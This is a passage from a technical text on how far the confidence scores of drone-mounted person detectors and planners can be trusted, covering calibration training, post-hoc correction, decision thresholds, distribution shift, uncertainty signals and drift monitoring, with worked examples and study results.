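Zhang and Su studied the effects of using the overlap rule to train a detector as well as to test it. Their data set, HIT-UAV, contains 2,898 infrared images that drones took by day and night from heights of 60 to 130 metres. On average, a person fills 0.09% of the image. They trained YOLOv8-s, a small and fast detector, on 2,029 of the images and tested it on 579.

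*Bridging Precision and Confidence* (2023) proposed a training method to improve calibration. Besides the usual penalties for missed and misplaced boxes, the method adds a penalty equal to the gap between the detector's score for a box and the correctness of that box. The paper reported lower calibration errors on several standard image sets, in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

The same idea can backfire with tiny people. A box that is two pixels to the side of a small figure has a low overlap with it, so training treats the box as mostly wrong and teaches the detector to give it a low score, even though the detector has found the person.

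As a replacement, Zhang and Su use the *normalised Wasserstein distance* (NWD). This treats each box as a soft-edged blob and measures how far one blob must move and stretch to match the other. Despite its name, a higher value means a better match. For two boxes of equal size the formula is simple:

NWD = e^(−d / 15.6)

Here d is the distance between the centres in pixels, and 15.6 pixels is the typical size of a person in the training images. The shift of 2 pixels along one axis and 1 along the other gives a distance of 2.24 pixels and an NWD of 0.87, whatever the size of the box.

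The researchers trained the detector three times in each of three ways and divided the test images into three groups by how clearly a person stands out from the nearby background. The table gives the average calibration error for the low, middle and high contrast groups, according to three different definitions of a correct box:

| Calibration training | Overlap | NWD | Centre within 3 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
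| None | 0.0689 / 0.0649 / 0.0653 | 0.0877 / 0.0895 / 0.0914 | 0.1054 / 0.1233 / 0.1322 |
| With overlap | 0.0761 / 0.0733 / 0.0682 | 0.0957 / 0.0993 / 0.0948 | 0.1204 / 0.1408 / 0.1384 |
| With NWD | 0.0711 / 0.0715 / 0.0671 | 0.0861 / 0.0914 / 0.0868 | 0.1113 / 0.1262 / 0.1309 |

Calibration training with the overlap rule made calibration worse in every group and by every definition. On the overlap measure, the error in the low-contrast group rose from 0.0689 to 0.0761. Training with NWD reversed much of this worsening without reducing detection accuracy. Among the 30% of detections with the highest scores, the measured error was 0.186 with overlap training and 0.153 with NWD training, though the researchers checked this on only one training run.

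NWD training compares much less favourably with no calibration training at all. On the overlap measure, the detector trained with NWD was still worse than the one without calibration training in all three groups. It was better in two groups on the NWD measure, and in only one on the centre measure. Zhang and Su fairly object that the overlap measure has the flaw they set out to fix. But the centre measure does not have this flaw, and the two detectors performed about equally on it.

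In the low-contrast group, the overlap training changed the results by about as much as the untreated detector's results varied between training runs, so the change could be due to chance. Zhang and Su also chose the strength of the calibration penalty after comparing six settings on the test images, which tends to overstate how well the chosen setting works.

NWD is also quite lenient with very small people. With the constant of 15.6, a box the same size as the person scores 0.53 when its centre is 10 pixels to one side of the person's centre. If the person is only 4 pixels wide, that box does not touch them at all. According to the study, NWD accepts 83.8% of the boxes that the overlap rule rejects, but those boxes were typically about 4.5 pixels off centre, so many of them would also fail the 3-pixel rule.

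The study's LaECE differs from the standard measure, which groups boxes by score. Zhang and Su instead take the gap between score and correctness for each box, average the gaps within each image, and then average over images. Suppose a detector scores five boxes at 0.8, and four fit perfectly while one is wrong. Grouped together, the boxes are perfectly calibrated, but Zhang and Su's method gives an error of (4 × 0.2 + 0.8) / 5 = 0.32. Their calculation also leaves out images in which the detector found nothing, so a person missed in such an image does not affect the result.

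In another experiment, Zhang and Su cut people out of low-contrast images and pasted them into high-contrast ones. Each person's pixels stayed the same, but the scores rose by about 0.15 compared with pastes between similar images. Scores fell by about 0.11 when people were moved from high-contrast images to low-contrast ones. The samples were small (44 and 36 pastes), but the results suggest that part of the score comes from the ground around a person. Operators can therefore see different scores for two equally visible people because one lies on warm pavement and the other on grass.

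The benefit was narrower on FLIR ADAS, a set of infrared street images in which people appear larger. Compared with overlap training, NWD training reduced the error in the low-contrast group, made little difference in the other two groups and slightly reduced detection accuracy. The method may therefore help drones that search from high up, but it was tested with only one detector and one set of drone images, so this may not hold for other cameras or heights.

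### Correcting scores after training

Engineers can also correct a detector's scores without changing the detector, a method called *post-hoc calibration*. They run the detector on labelled images that it did not train on, compare its scores with how often its detections are correct, and fit a formula that converts each score into an estimated probability of being correct.

*Temperature scaling* divides every raw number by one constant, the temperature, before the sigmoid step. A temperature above 1 pulls all scores towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. In the worked example, boxes scored 0.8 are right 65% of the time. A temperature of 2.24 lowers their score to 0.65, but it also raises the 0.4 scores, which were already correct, to about 0.455. The ECE rises from 0.0375 to 0.041, even though the boxes on the operator's screen now have accurate scores.

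*Platt scaling* multiplies the raw number by one constant and adds another. With two constants, it can correct both groups in the example. *Isotonic regression* is more flexible and fits a curve to the observed results, requiring only that the curve never falls as the raw score rises. If boxes scored 0.6 are right 50% of the time and an equal number scored 0.7 are right 45% of the time, the method gives both groups 47.5%.

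*Cal-DETR* (2023) presents a method that builds calibration into training, and reports that it beat post-hoc correction. Kuzucu and colleagues found that the comparison had been unfair. Earlier studies had used only temperature scaling, and had fitted it on a different collection of images from the one in the test. The researchers repeated the comparison on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, with errors in percentage points and lower values better:

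| Method | D-ECE | LaECE |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 12.8 | 13.2 |
| Cal-DETR | 8.7 | 12.9 |
| Platt scaling, fitted for D-ECE | 0.9 | 16.3 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted for D-ECE | 1.3 | 15.7 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted for LaECE | 10.2 | 8.9 |

Isotonic regression cut the D-ECE to 1.3, against 8.7 for Cal-DETR, without retraining the detector. Kuzucu and colleagues designed these versions of the correction methods, so they had a stake in the result, but the difference is large. They also found that calibration training looks better than it is partly because the ordinary detectors it is compared with were poorly trained. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, an ordinary detector trained for longer and on larger images had a D-ECE of 2.9, while Cal-DETR trained the same way had 4.0.

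The table also shows that the two measures conflict, since fitting the scores for D-ECE made LaECE worse than with no calibration. A correct box with an overlap of 0.6 should score close to 1 if the score means "there is an object here" and 0.6 if it describes how well the box fits. A rescuer deciding whether to look more closely needs the first meaning. A drone flying around an obstacle also needs the position of the obstacle's edges. A manufacturer that calls its scores calibrated should state which meaning it used.

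Post-hoc correction depends on the images used to fit it and on their labels. When Kuzucu and colleagues fitted isotonic regression on a different collection of photographs, distribution shift raised the D-ECE to 14.2, worse than with no correction. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, worked mainly with medical images and found that calibration methods are more sensitive to wrong labels than training is. Labelling mistakes are also plausible in infrared drone images, where a person may be a smudge a few pixels wide.

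Evidence from drones is thin, and Zhang and Su note that most work on detector calibration uses general image sets in which objects are fairly large. In their own tests, isotonic regression reduced the overlap-based error of the overlap-trained detector to 0.0671, 0.0635 and 0.0611 in the three contrast groups, lower than NWD training achieved. Temperature scaling lowered the error in the low-contrast group but raised it in the other two. On the NWD measure, temperature scaling had the lowest errors of all, which Zhang and Su attribute to a general shift in the scores rather than better agreement with correctness. They also argue that a detector trained with NWD needs no correction step during flight, whereas engineers must refit an isotonic curve whenever the sensor, the height or the type of scene changes.

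*Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) tested temperature scaling on a detector that looks for drones and whose scores were already well calibrated. The ECE rose slightly, from 0.051 to 0.058, and the tracking results got worse. The fitted temperature of 0.626 pushed low scores lower. A box that scored 0.35 before the correction would have scored 0.27 after it, below the system's tracking threshold of 0.3. Anyone who recalibrates a detector therefore has to reset its thresholds, or the correction will change which objects the operator sees.

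### When a score justifies a closer look

A calibrated score lets an operator weigh the likely harm from acting against the likely harm from doing nothing. Suppose a search drone detects a possible person, and p is the probability that the detection is correct. If the drone turns back to check and nobody is there, it has wasted some time and battery, a loss we can call C_false. If the drone flies on and somebody was there, the loss is C_miss.

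The expected cost of checking is (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected cost of flying on is p × C_miss. Checking is the better choice when p × C_miss is larger than (1 − p) × C_false, which gives:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If missing a person is 49 times as bad as a wasted check, the threshold for investigating a detection is a probability of 1 / (1 + 49) = 0.02 that it is a person. At that probability, checking and not checking have the same expected loss, since 0.98 × 1 = 0.02 × 49. The drone should therefore investigate a detection that is 95% likely to be nothing, because the remaining 5% is above the threshold.

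A threshold of 0.5 is right only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. The drop-zone system by Ghazanfari and Wei, for example, marks a pixel as hazardous at 0.5. If its values were calibrated, that threshold would give the same weight to overlooking a child as to needlessly rejecting a patch of lawn. Kuzucu and colleagues choose their thresholds with an accuracy measure that also weights a missed object and a false box equally. This is reasonable for comparing detectors but unsuitable for a search.

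The formula uses the true probability, so an operator can't apply it directly to an uncorrected score. If boxes scored 0.10 contain people only 2% of the time, the threshold on the screen should be 0.10. If calibration training has pushed down the scores of people who appear tiny, the threshold should be lower than 0.02.

Many calibration tests leave out the low scores that matter most here. A D-ECE that counts only boxes above 0.3 provides no evidence about boxes near 0.02. Even with 800 independent detections in that range, the measured rate would have a standard error of about half a percentage point. The threshold for a delivery drone could be far lower. If injuring someone is 10,000 times as bad as cancelling a delivery, the drone should stop at a probability of 0.0001, and checking the accuracy of scores that low would take many thousands of labelled detections.

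One check can also leave less time for others. The paper on the low-power chip recommends discarding low-confidence detections, because every needless check reduces the area that the drone can search. The formula that gave a threshold of 0.02 can account for this by including the lost search time in C_false. If that makes C_false five times as large, the threshold rises to 5 / (5 + 49), or about 0.09. When there is time for only a few checks, the drone should start with the detections that have the highest probabilities.

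A low threshold also can't recover people the detector never boxed. A threshold chosen on one set of images doesn't guarantee the same miss rate in other weather. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes this point about detectors for cars.

### Scores from successive video frames

A drone's camera may take 30 frames a second, so an operator often sees the same box many times. These repeated detections are not necessarily independent evidence. If five frames each give a score of 0.6, the chance that all five detections are wrong is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, but only if the scores are calibrated and independent.

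But the frames are not independent. At 30 frames a second, five frames cover a sixth of a second, and the detector receives almost the same pixels each time. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* describes even frames taken seconds apart on one flight as near-duplicates. If the detector mistakes a patch of warm pavement for a person in the first frame, it will probably make the same mistake in the next four. The chance that all five are wrong is therefore close to 40%.

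Statisticians have a formula for the number of independent observations in a set of related ones. If n frames have errors with a correlation of r, then:

effective number of frames = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation between frames is 0.9, 30 frames are worth about 1.1 independent frames. Even at a correlation of 0.5, they are worth fewer than two. The correlation varies from scene to scene, so these figures only illustrate how little a long run of similar frames can add.

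Requiring a box to appear in several consecutive frames before an alarm sounds can still be useful. It removes boxes that random image noise creates in a single frame, but not boxes around a rock that keeps looking like a person.

Evidence builds up faster when the view changes. A second pass from another direction may show that a detected shape is flat, and a thermal camera may show that it is cold. In airborne optical sectioning, a technique for searching forests, software combines thermal images from many points along the flight path. Leaves may hide a person from one position but not from the next, so the combined image can show someone whom no single frame shows clearly.

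Repeated frames cause the same problem in calibration tests as successive log entries do in tests of the navigation filter. If a detector draws 300 boxes around one person in 10 seconds, the data still cover only one person. If some of those frames are used to fit a correction and others to test it, the correction will look better than it is. Putting each flight entirely in one set or the other avoids this. It also matches how a search drone is used, since it usually flies over ground the detector has never seen.

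## How far scores can be trusted in unfamiliar conditions

A search team may calibrate its detector on summer flights over farmland and then need it over a snowfield in January. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained or calibrated and those in which it is used. After the shift, the detector still returns scores between 0 and 1, and the operator can't tell from the scores alone if detections scored 0.8 are no longer correct about 80% of the time.

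Images may look different from those in training because of snow, dust, darkness or a new camera. The objects may be new, such as a kind of tent that appeared in no training picture, or familiar objects may be rarer or more common than before. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026), a survey of detectors in new conditions, adds changes in context, such as the size of objects and the background behind them, which a drone can cause just by climbing. These changes also occur together, as when a January search brings snow, unfamiliar winter clothing and fewer walkers.

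### When people are rarer or commoner

A change in how often an object appears is the easiest to correct, because it needs only arithmetic. Suppose engineers calibrated a detector on images in which half the candidate boxes contained a person. The drone now searches empty moorland, where one candidate in twenty is a person and the rest are rocks, sheep and warm patches of ground. If people and rocks each look the same as before, the correction is:

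new odds = old odds × (odds of a person among the new candidates / odds among the old ones)

The odds are the probability divided by one minus the probability, so a score of 0.8 has odds of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The odds that a candidate is a person were 1 among the old candidates and are 1/19 among the new ones. Multiplying the score's odds by 1/19 gives 4/19, or about 0.21, which is a probability of 0.21 / 1.21, or about 0.17.

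Counting boxes gives the same answer. Suppose the calibration images had 1,000 people and 1,000 other objects, and the detector gave a score of 0.8 to 80 of the people and 20 of the others. On the moor, there would be 19,000 other objects for every 1,000 people. At the same rates, the detector would give 0.8 to 80 people and 380 other objects, so only 17% of the 460 objects with that score would be people.

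| Score on the screen | Probability if 1 in 20 candidates is a person | Probability if 1 in 100 is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The correction keeps the boxes in the same order, so an operator who checks the highest scores first can keep doing so. But it changes the score threshold for checking a box. In the earlier example, the threshold for checking a possible person was a probability of 0.02. If one candidate in twenty is a person, that probability corresponds to an uncorrected score of 0.28.

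Nobody knows the new rate before the search, so the team has to estimate it from similar searches or from the first detections it checks. The table shows how much a wrong estimate matters. The calculation will also be wrong if the moor's rocks look more like people than the rocks in the calibration images did.

### Calibration in fog, rain, snow and darkness

Most recent measurements of detectors in changed weather come from cars. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 road images taken on clear days. They then tested them, without any adjustment, on a different collection of road images taken in fog, rain, snow and at night. Night did the most damage:

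| Detector | ECE, clear day | ECE, night | Fall in average precision at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.016 | 0.014 | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.020 | 0.014 | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.014 | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.256 | 50% |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.579 | 63% |

The three YOLO detectors lost more than half their accuracy, while their expected calibration error (ECE) fell slightly. The results for people help explain why. At night, 74% of the boxes YOLO11m labelled as people were correct, almost the same as the 75% by day, but the share of people it found dropped from 55% to 36%. The ECE does not include those extra misses, and boxes with scores near zero may also be keeping it low.

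Results differed widely between classes, which the averages don't show. YOLO11m's average precision at night fell by 22% for cars, 78% for buses and 91% for trucks, though the night images contained only 22 trucks. Fog barely affected any of the detectors. DETR was already weak on clear days, with an average precision of 0.28 compared with 0.68 for YOLO11m, so its poor calibration may partly reflect how it was trained for this study. Each detector was trained only once.

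Other road studies also found that misses were the main problem. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* cites one in which a detector applied to unfamiliar road images erred mostly by missing objects. In another, isotonic regression improved calibration in artificial fog, but the fog still made the detector less accurate. Deshmukh and colleagues add that improving a detector's later stages can't recover objects it never proposed.

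There is much less evidence from drones. The earlier test in simulated low light, in which detectors found nobody, measured detection but not calibration. Zhang and Su did not test their detector in new conditions, but its reliance on the ground around a person shows one way that new conditions could change the scores. Training it on people in their original surroundings raised the calibration error by 0.023 in low-contrast scenes without reducing detection accuracy. A change from warm ground in July to frozen ground in January could therefore change the scores even if the people look the same.

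### Which corrections survive the shift

A correction fitted in the old conditions may do almost nothing in the new ones. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, tested this on images of digits, which are far simpler than drone images. They trained a small network called LeNet-5 on two collections of digits and tested it on another. MNIST contains handwritten digits, USPS digits from post, and SVHN house numbers photographed in the street. The table gives the ECE in per cent:

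| Correction | Needed from the new conditions | MNIST | USPS | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 27.3 | 22.9 | 61.9 |
| Temperature scaling | Nothing | 27.7 | 22.7 | 61.3 |
| Dong and colleagues' method | Images without labels | 8.5 | 8.1 | 21.5 |
| Calibration on the new digits | Images with labels | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Temperature scaling fitted on the old digits did not help on the new ones. Adjusting with unlabelled images of the new digits removed roughly two thirds of the error, and using labelled images removed nearly all of it. A drone team could collect unlabelled images in one flight over the new terrain, but to label them it would also need someone who can identify what they show.

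Dong and colleagues also prove that scores can stay calibrated when the images change. A score of 0.8 remains as reliable as before if the images that receive it in the new conditions are, on average, as likely to be classified correctly as those that received it in the old ones. Their method trains the network towards meeting this condition, using the network's own estimates of how likely each label is. The method assumes that the same image would have the same probability of each label in both sets of conditions, and it does not cover changes in how common the classes are.

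Some corrections help without any images from the new conditions. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 classifiers on eight data sets. These include everyday photographs, mammograms and tissue slides, but no drone images. The shifts were real, such as a different scanner or region.

For a single model, the best approach was to add unrelated photographs of textures to the images used to fit the correction. About one texture for every ten ordinary images worked well. With these added, plain temperature scaling did at least as well as a method designed for shifts, probably because the textures force the correction to lower the scores of images the model cannot recognise. On several data sets, however, adding textures made calibration worse in familiar conditions.

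Models that started from a large pretrained network were better calibrated after a shift than models trained from scratch. Averaging three separately trained models also helped. Averaging worked best when each model was corrected first and the textures were left out, since they often made the averaged scores worse.

None of this adds a class that the detector lacks. If the detector labels a new kind of tent "vehicle" with a score of 0.9, the team needs labelled pictures of the tent, first to discover the error and then to retrain the detector to correct it.

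### Signals that an image is unfamiliar

Several methods are designed to flag scores that may be unreliable, so that the drone can slow down, climb or request help. They differ in what they compute and how much of the drone's limited processing power they use.

#### Ensembles and dropout sampling

An *ensemble* is a group of models trained separately for the same task. The models should mostly agree on familiar images, but their answers may vary widely on unfamiliar ones because their training did not determine what the answer should be.

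Suppose two models score a box at 0.95 and 0.05. The average is 0.5, the same as if both had scored it at 0.5. Engineers can distinguish the two cases with *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a score of 0.5 and 0.29 bits for a score of 0.95 or 0.05. They take the entropy of the average score and subtract the average of the models' entropies. The result is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits when the models disagree, which suggests epistemic uncertainty, and 1 − 1 = 0 bits when both give 0.5, which suggests that the picture itself is ambiguous.

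*Dropout sampling* gets a similar spread from one model. The software switches off a random selection of the network's internal units, runs the image through the rest, and repeats this with other selections. This takes less memory than storing several models, but it doesn't save computing time. If one run takes 30 milliseconds, five in a row take 150, and a drone flying at 10 metres a second covers 1.5 metres in that time.

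Both methods fail when the models make the same mistake, which is likely if they were all trained on the same pictures. If every model misses the cable above a garden, there are no boxes around it to compare.

#### Out-of-distribution detectors

An *out-of-distribution detector* measures how much each image or object differs from the training pictures and flags any that exceed a set limit. One version uses the *energy*, a number the software calculates from the network's raw outputs. Softmax gives the first class a score of 0.88 whether the raw outputs are 10 and 8 or 2 and 0, because it depends only on the difference between them. The energy also depends on how large the outputs are, and weak outputs for every class suggest an unfamiliar object. Calculating the energy takes very little computation.

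Other versions measure the distance between the network's internal summary of an object and stored summaries of training pictures. Ten thousand summaries of 512 numbers each take up about 20 megabytes, and the software has to search them for every object. Roschewitz and colleagues tested a correction that uses such distances to adjust each score. The correction clearly improved calibration on mammograms, but it made calibration worse in some tests on tissue slides and had little effect on many of the other data sets.

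The limit for flagging an image as unfamiliar is hard to set. If 5% of familiar images are flagged by mistake, a camera taking 30 frames a second produces about 90 false flags a minute. The check can flag harmless novelties, such as fresh road markings, yet may miss a rock that the network represents much like a crouching person. A check on the whole image can also miss an unfamiliar object that fills only a few pixels.

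#### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* replaces the single answer with a list of possible answers and guarantees how often the list will include the right one. Engineers might take 99 labelled boxes that the detector did not train on and subtract the score of each box's true class from 1. For a 90% guarantee, they take the 90th smallest result, since 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If that result is 0.7, the software will list every class that scores at least 0.3. An operator might then see "person or rock" instead of "person 0.55".

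The method works with any detector, even a badly calibrated one, and adds only a simple comparison for each class during flight. Its *coverage guarantee* is that the list will contain the true class at least 90% of the time, averaged over many calibrations and many new boxes. The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, meaning the new box must come from the same mix as the calibration boxes. Snow can break this assumption, and the lists may then contain the true class much less than 90% of the time, without any warning. Near-identical frames from one flight also break the assumption.

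The guarantee also applies only to all boxes taken together. If 50 of 1,000 boxes contain people, the lists could leave out "person" for all 50 and still be right for the other 950. Setting a separate limit for people solves this. The guarantee then holds for people even if they become rarer, as long as they look the same. Setting that limit requires enough labelled boxes that contain people.

#### Evidential networks

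In a single run, an *evidential network* is designed to separate doubt about an ambiguous picture from lack of knowledge. For each class, it outputs an amount of evidence, which is zero or more. The software adds 1 to each amount and sums the results to get a total, S. The probability of a class is its evidence plus 1, divided by S. The uncertainty, also called *vacuity*, is the number of classes divided by S.

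| Evidence for person | Evidence for background | S | Probability of person | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 9 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.0 |

The last two rows have the same probability, but only the last has high vacuity. Estimating vacuity takes less computation than running five models, but the network learns from familiar pictures how much evidence to assign, so there is no guarantee that it will assign little to an unfamiliar one.

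Combining two evidential sensors can also hide a conflict between them. Suppose a colour camera gives a belief of 0.9 to "person" and an infrared camera gives 0.9 to "background", each with a vacuity of 0.1. A common method, the Dempster–Shafer rule, divides the product of the two vacuities by one minus the conflict. The conflict here is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the combined vacuity is 0.01 / 0.19, or about 0.05. The reported uncertainty is therefore about half that of either sensor, even though the two contradict each other.

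### A test on detectors that watch for drones

*Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* tests whether vacuity can be used to find a detector's mistakes. The detectors look for drones in paired colour and infrared video, and the drones do not carry the camera. Most of them are tiny in the frame, typically covering about 40 pixels.

The study measures how often a wrong detection gets a higher vacuity than a correct one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Over all detections, two versions of the evidential detector reached 0.96 and 0.97. But 85% of those detections were errors, and most of the errors had such low ordinary detection scores that those scores ranked them just as well. Among detections with an ordinary score of at least 0.3, the ones an operator might see, the result for vacuity fell to 0.82, while the ordinary score reached 0.87.

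As a control, the researchers cut out the area around each detection, enlarged it and ran it through the same network. Vacuity's score for ranking errors fell to 0.71 for one version and 0.60 for the other. If the network had been recognising doubtful objects from their own appearance, it should have kept much of its earlier success. The drop suggests the high scores depended heavily on the full image and its many easy errors.

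In the control, a target about 6 pixels across was enlarged more than 60 times, and the network received the same crop in place of both the colour and the infrared image. The crops were therefore unfamiliar too, which may account for part of the drop. The study calls this test exploratory.

Vacuity was no more useful as a filter in the study's infrared tracking experiment. Replacing the ordinary detector with an evidential one raised the number of false boxes on the 1,735 frames without a drone from 80 to 290. Rejecting detections with high vacuity reduced this to 117, but among the detector's own outputs, the filter removed 17 correct detections and only one false one.

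*Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) reports a similar result for colour and infrared cameras. The combined uncertainty was well calibrated, but an estimate of the error in the box's position was usually better at finding failures, most of which were badly placed boxes. With the infrared camera alone, the reverse was true, so an operator could not rely on either signal for every camera.

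Temperature scaling did not help the paired-video detector either. Its ECE was 0.051 before scaling and 0.058 after, but these figures cover different sets of boxes, because scaling pushed many of the 102,801 original detections below the study's minimum score and left about 41,000.

### Checking for drift with confirmed and rejected detections

A team that checks its detections can use the results to test whether its calibrated scores still hold. The scores of the checked detections should add up to roughly the number confirmed. Forty separate detections scored at 0.8, for example, should give about 32 confirmations, with a standard deviation of 2.5. If the team confirms only 22, the shortfall is about four standard deviations, and chance is a very unlikely explanation.

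A fleet manager can run the comparison continuously. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, use a *cumulative sum chart* (CUSUM), a running total that rises when outcomes no longer fit the scores. The manager first chooses the smallest change worth catching, such as a halving of the odds, which gives δ = 0.5. For a detection with score p, the chart then adds:

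- ln(δ / (δp + 1 − p)) if someone confirms the detection;
- ln(1 / (δp + 1 − p)) if someone rejects it.

At a score of 0.8, each confirmation lowers the total by 0.18 and each rejection raises it by 0.51. The total never goes below zero. If four in five detections are real, it falls by 0.04 per detection on average and stays near zero. If the odds halve, so that only two in three are real, it climbs by about 0.05 per detection on average. To set the alarm level, the software simulates thousands of outcomes assuming the scores are correct, and picks a level that the total rarely exceeds in those simulations.

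In simulations with one outcome at a time, charts of this kind gave a false alarm after about 230 outcomes on average when the scores were correct. When the odds had halved, they gave an alarm after about 38. A stricter alarm level makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones.

Franck and colleagues also tested the chart on new objects, using small photographs rather than drone images. They trained a network to tell vehicles from animals without showing it any birds or aeroplanes, and corrected its scores. The chart raised no alarm for 3,500 images. Birds and aeroplanes then began to make up half of the images, and the chart raised an alarm after 33 more. New objects that appear only now and then would take longer to detect.

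The direction of the change also affects whether a chart detects it. Four charts, each tuned to a different kind of error, were tested on these images, and two never raised an alarm. A manager who does not know which kind of error to expect should therefore run several charts.

An alarm does not identify the cause, and Franck and colleagues advise against simply refitting the scores. The manager should first check whether the software has changed, whether the season or time of day is different, and whether a new kind of object has appeared. If the odds of confirmation have dropped by a similar factor at every score, people may have become rarer, and the odds correction can deal with that. If most of the rejected boxes show the same new tent, the detector needs more training pictures.

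Drone teams also have to choose which detections to count. Thirty boxes on one hiker should count as one outcome. If the team checks only boxes that score above 0.5, the chart provides no evidence about lower scores, so the team should also check a random sample of lower-scoring boxes. The person who confirms or rejects a detection should preferably not see its score, because a high score may influence the decision. The chart also leaves out people the detector missed. To estimate how many there are, someone has to search a random sample of complete images by eye or fly the drone over volunteers whose positions are known.

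## Confidence in a decision or in the whole mission

After a search drone detects a possible hiker, its planner ranks the available routes to the spot and picks the best one. It can do this without estimating whether that route will work. Engineers can extract several numbers from a planner that look like confidence, but most of them contain information only about the choice, not about whether the route will work.

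### The best option can still be a bad one

A planner that scores its options by expected reward produces a *margin*, the difference between the two highest scores. A learned policy, a network trained to match situations with actions, often produces an *action probability*, how often it would pick a given action if it chose at random in proportion to its outputs. A *predicted success rate* is the share of simulated or past attempts that met the goal.

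Suppose a fixed-wing drone over a lake has almost no battery left. Heading for the shore gives it a 12% chance of landing safely, and circling gives it 1%. If a safe landing earns a reward of 100 and a loss earns 0, the expected rewards are 12 and 1. A policy might turn these into action probabilities with softmax, after dividing them by a temperature of 2:

probability of heading for the shore = 1 / (1 + e^(−(12 − 1) / 2)) = 0.996

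A second drone, with a full battery, can pass a tree on the left or the right and has a 99% chance of success either way.

| Situation | Margin | Action probability | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low battery, shore or circle | 11 | 0.996 | 12% |
| Full battery, left or right of a tree | 0 | 0.5 | 99% |

An operator who saw only the action probabilities would worry about the wrong drone.

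The margin and the action probability also depend on the designers' settings. Multiplying every reward by 10 raises the margin over the lake to 110. With the original rewards, a temperature of 10 lowers the action probability from 0.996 to 0.75. Neither change affects the drone's 12% chance of reaching the shore. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) points out that an expected reward also reduces all possible outcomes to their average. A plan that always earns 10 has the same expected reward as one that earns 100 half the time and loses 80 the other half.

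### Erratic steering as a warning sign

Engineers can also ignore the planner's internal numbers and look for instructions that keep changing. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such instructions come before dangerous flying. It defines decision uncertainty as the likelihood that the control system gives inconsistent, unsteady or contradictory movement instructions within a short time. By this definition, a drone that flies steadily towards a wall has low uncertainty.

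The study used PX4's obstacle avoidance module, which changes the autopilot's planned waypoints when they lead too close to an obstacle. The simulated drone had one forward-facing stereo camera, so it had to turn to look for a way around the obstacle.

A program called Surrealist placed two boxes in the drone's path, then repeatedly moved, resized and rotated one of them to make the flight harder. It favoured layouts that left the drone little room and made it take different paths on repeated runs. It ran each layout nine times, because the same layout can produce a safe flight in one run and a crash in another. This gave about 5,000 flights, from which the researchers selected the most varied group for training and testing. They also tested on flights from an earlier study, in which Surrealist had designed the layouts mainly to cause safety failures.

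Three of the researchers independently labelled the test flights from plots of the flight path, and the majority decided each label. They called a flight unsafe if the drone came within 1 metre of an obstacle, or came within 3 metres on a path that suggested a high risk of collision. They called a flight uncertain if part of the path was erratic or inconsistent, but ignored occasional changes of direction as the drone discovered its surroundings. The labellers disagreed on 10.5% of the varied flights and 6.5% of the earlier ones.

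| | Varied layouts | Earlier layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled flights | 189 | 542 |
| Uncertain flights that were unsafe | 16 of 32 (50%) | 123 of 166 (74%) |
| Steady flights that were unsafe | 9 of 157 (6%) | 15 of 376 (4%) |
| Unsafe flights that were uncertain | 16 of 25 (64%) | 123 of 138 (89%) |

Erratic steering was a useful warning sign in these tests, since uncertain flights were roughly 9 to 19 times as likely to be unsafe as steady ones. But 24 of the 163 unsafe flights were steady. In two of these, the drone adjusted its direction several times and then steadily followed a dangerous route.

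The link may look stronger than it is, because the same people judged safety and uncertainty from the same plots, which highlighted how close the drone came to the boxes. Knowing that a flight ended badly could have made its earlier turns look more erratic.

#### How Superialist raises an alarm

Khatiri and colleagues then built Superialist, a detector for erratic steering during flight. It uses an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. After training on ordinary flying, the network reconstructs familiar patterns more accurately than unfamiliar ones, so a large reconstruction error suggests unusual behaviour.

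The network's input is the heading that the avoidance module commands, recorded as 25 values over five seconds. The software subtracts their average so that a northbound and an eastbound flight look alike. The researchers left out position because the network overfitted its training data when they included it. They trained it on 17,191 five-second windows, using only those after which the drone stayed more than 3 metres from any obstacle for 50 seconds.

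A new window starts every 2.5 seconds, and the alarm sounds when the average error over four windows in a row, which cover 12.5 seconds of flight, exceeds 0.3. Averaging keeps a normal turn at a waypoint from setting off the alarm, but it also delays the response to a sudden problem.

| | Varied layouts | Earlier layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms that were on uncertain flights (precision) | 90% | 96% |
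| Uncertain flights that set off an alarm (recall) | 84% | 93% |
| Alarms that were on unsafe flights (precision) | 43% | 74% |
| Unsafe flights that set off an alarm (recall) | 52% | 87% |
| Average time from first alarm to within 1 metre of an obstacle | 50 s | 42 s |

#### What "up to" conceals

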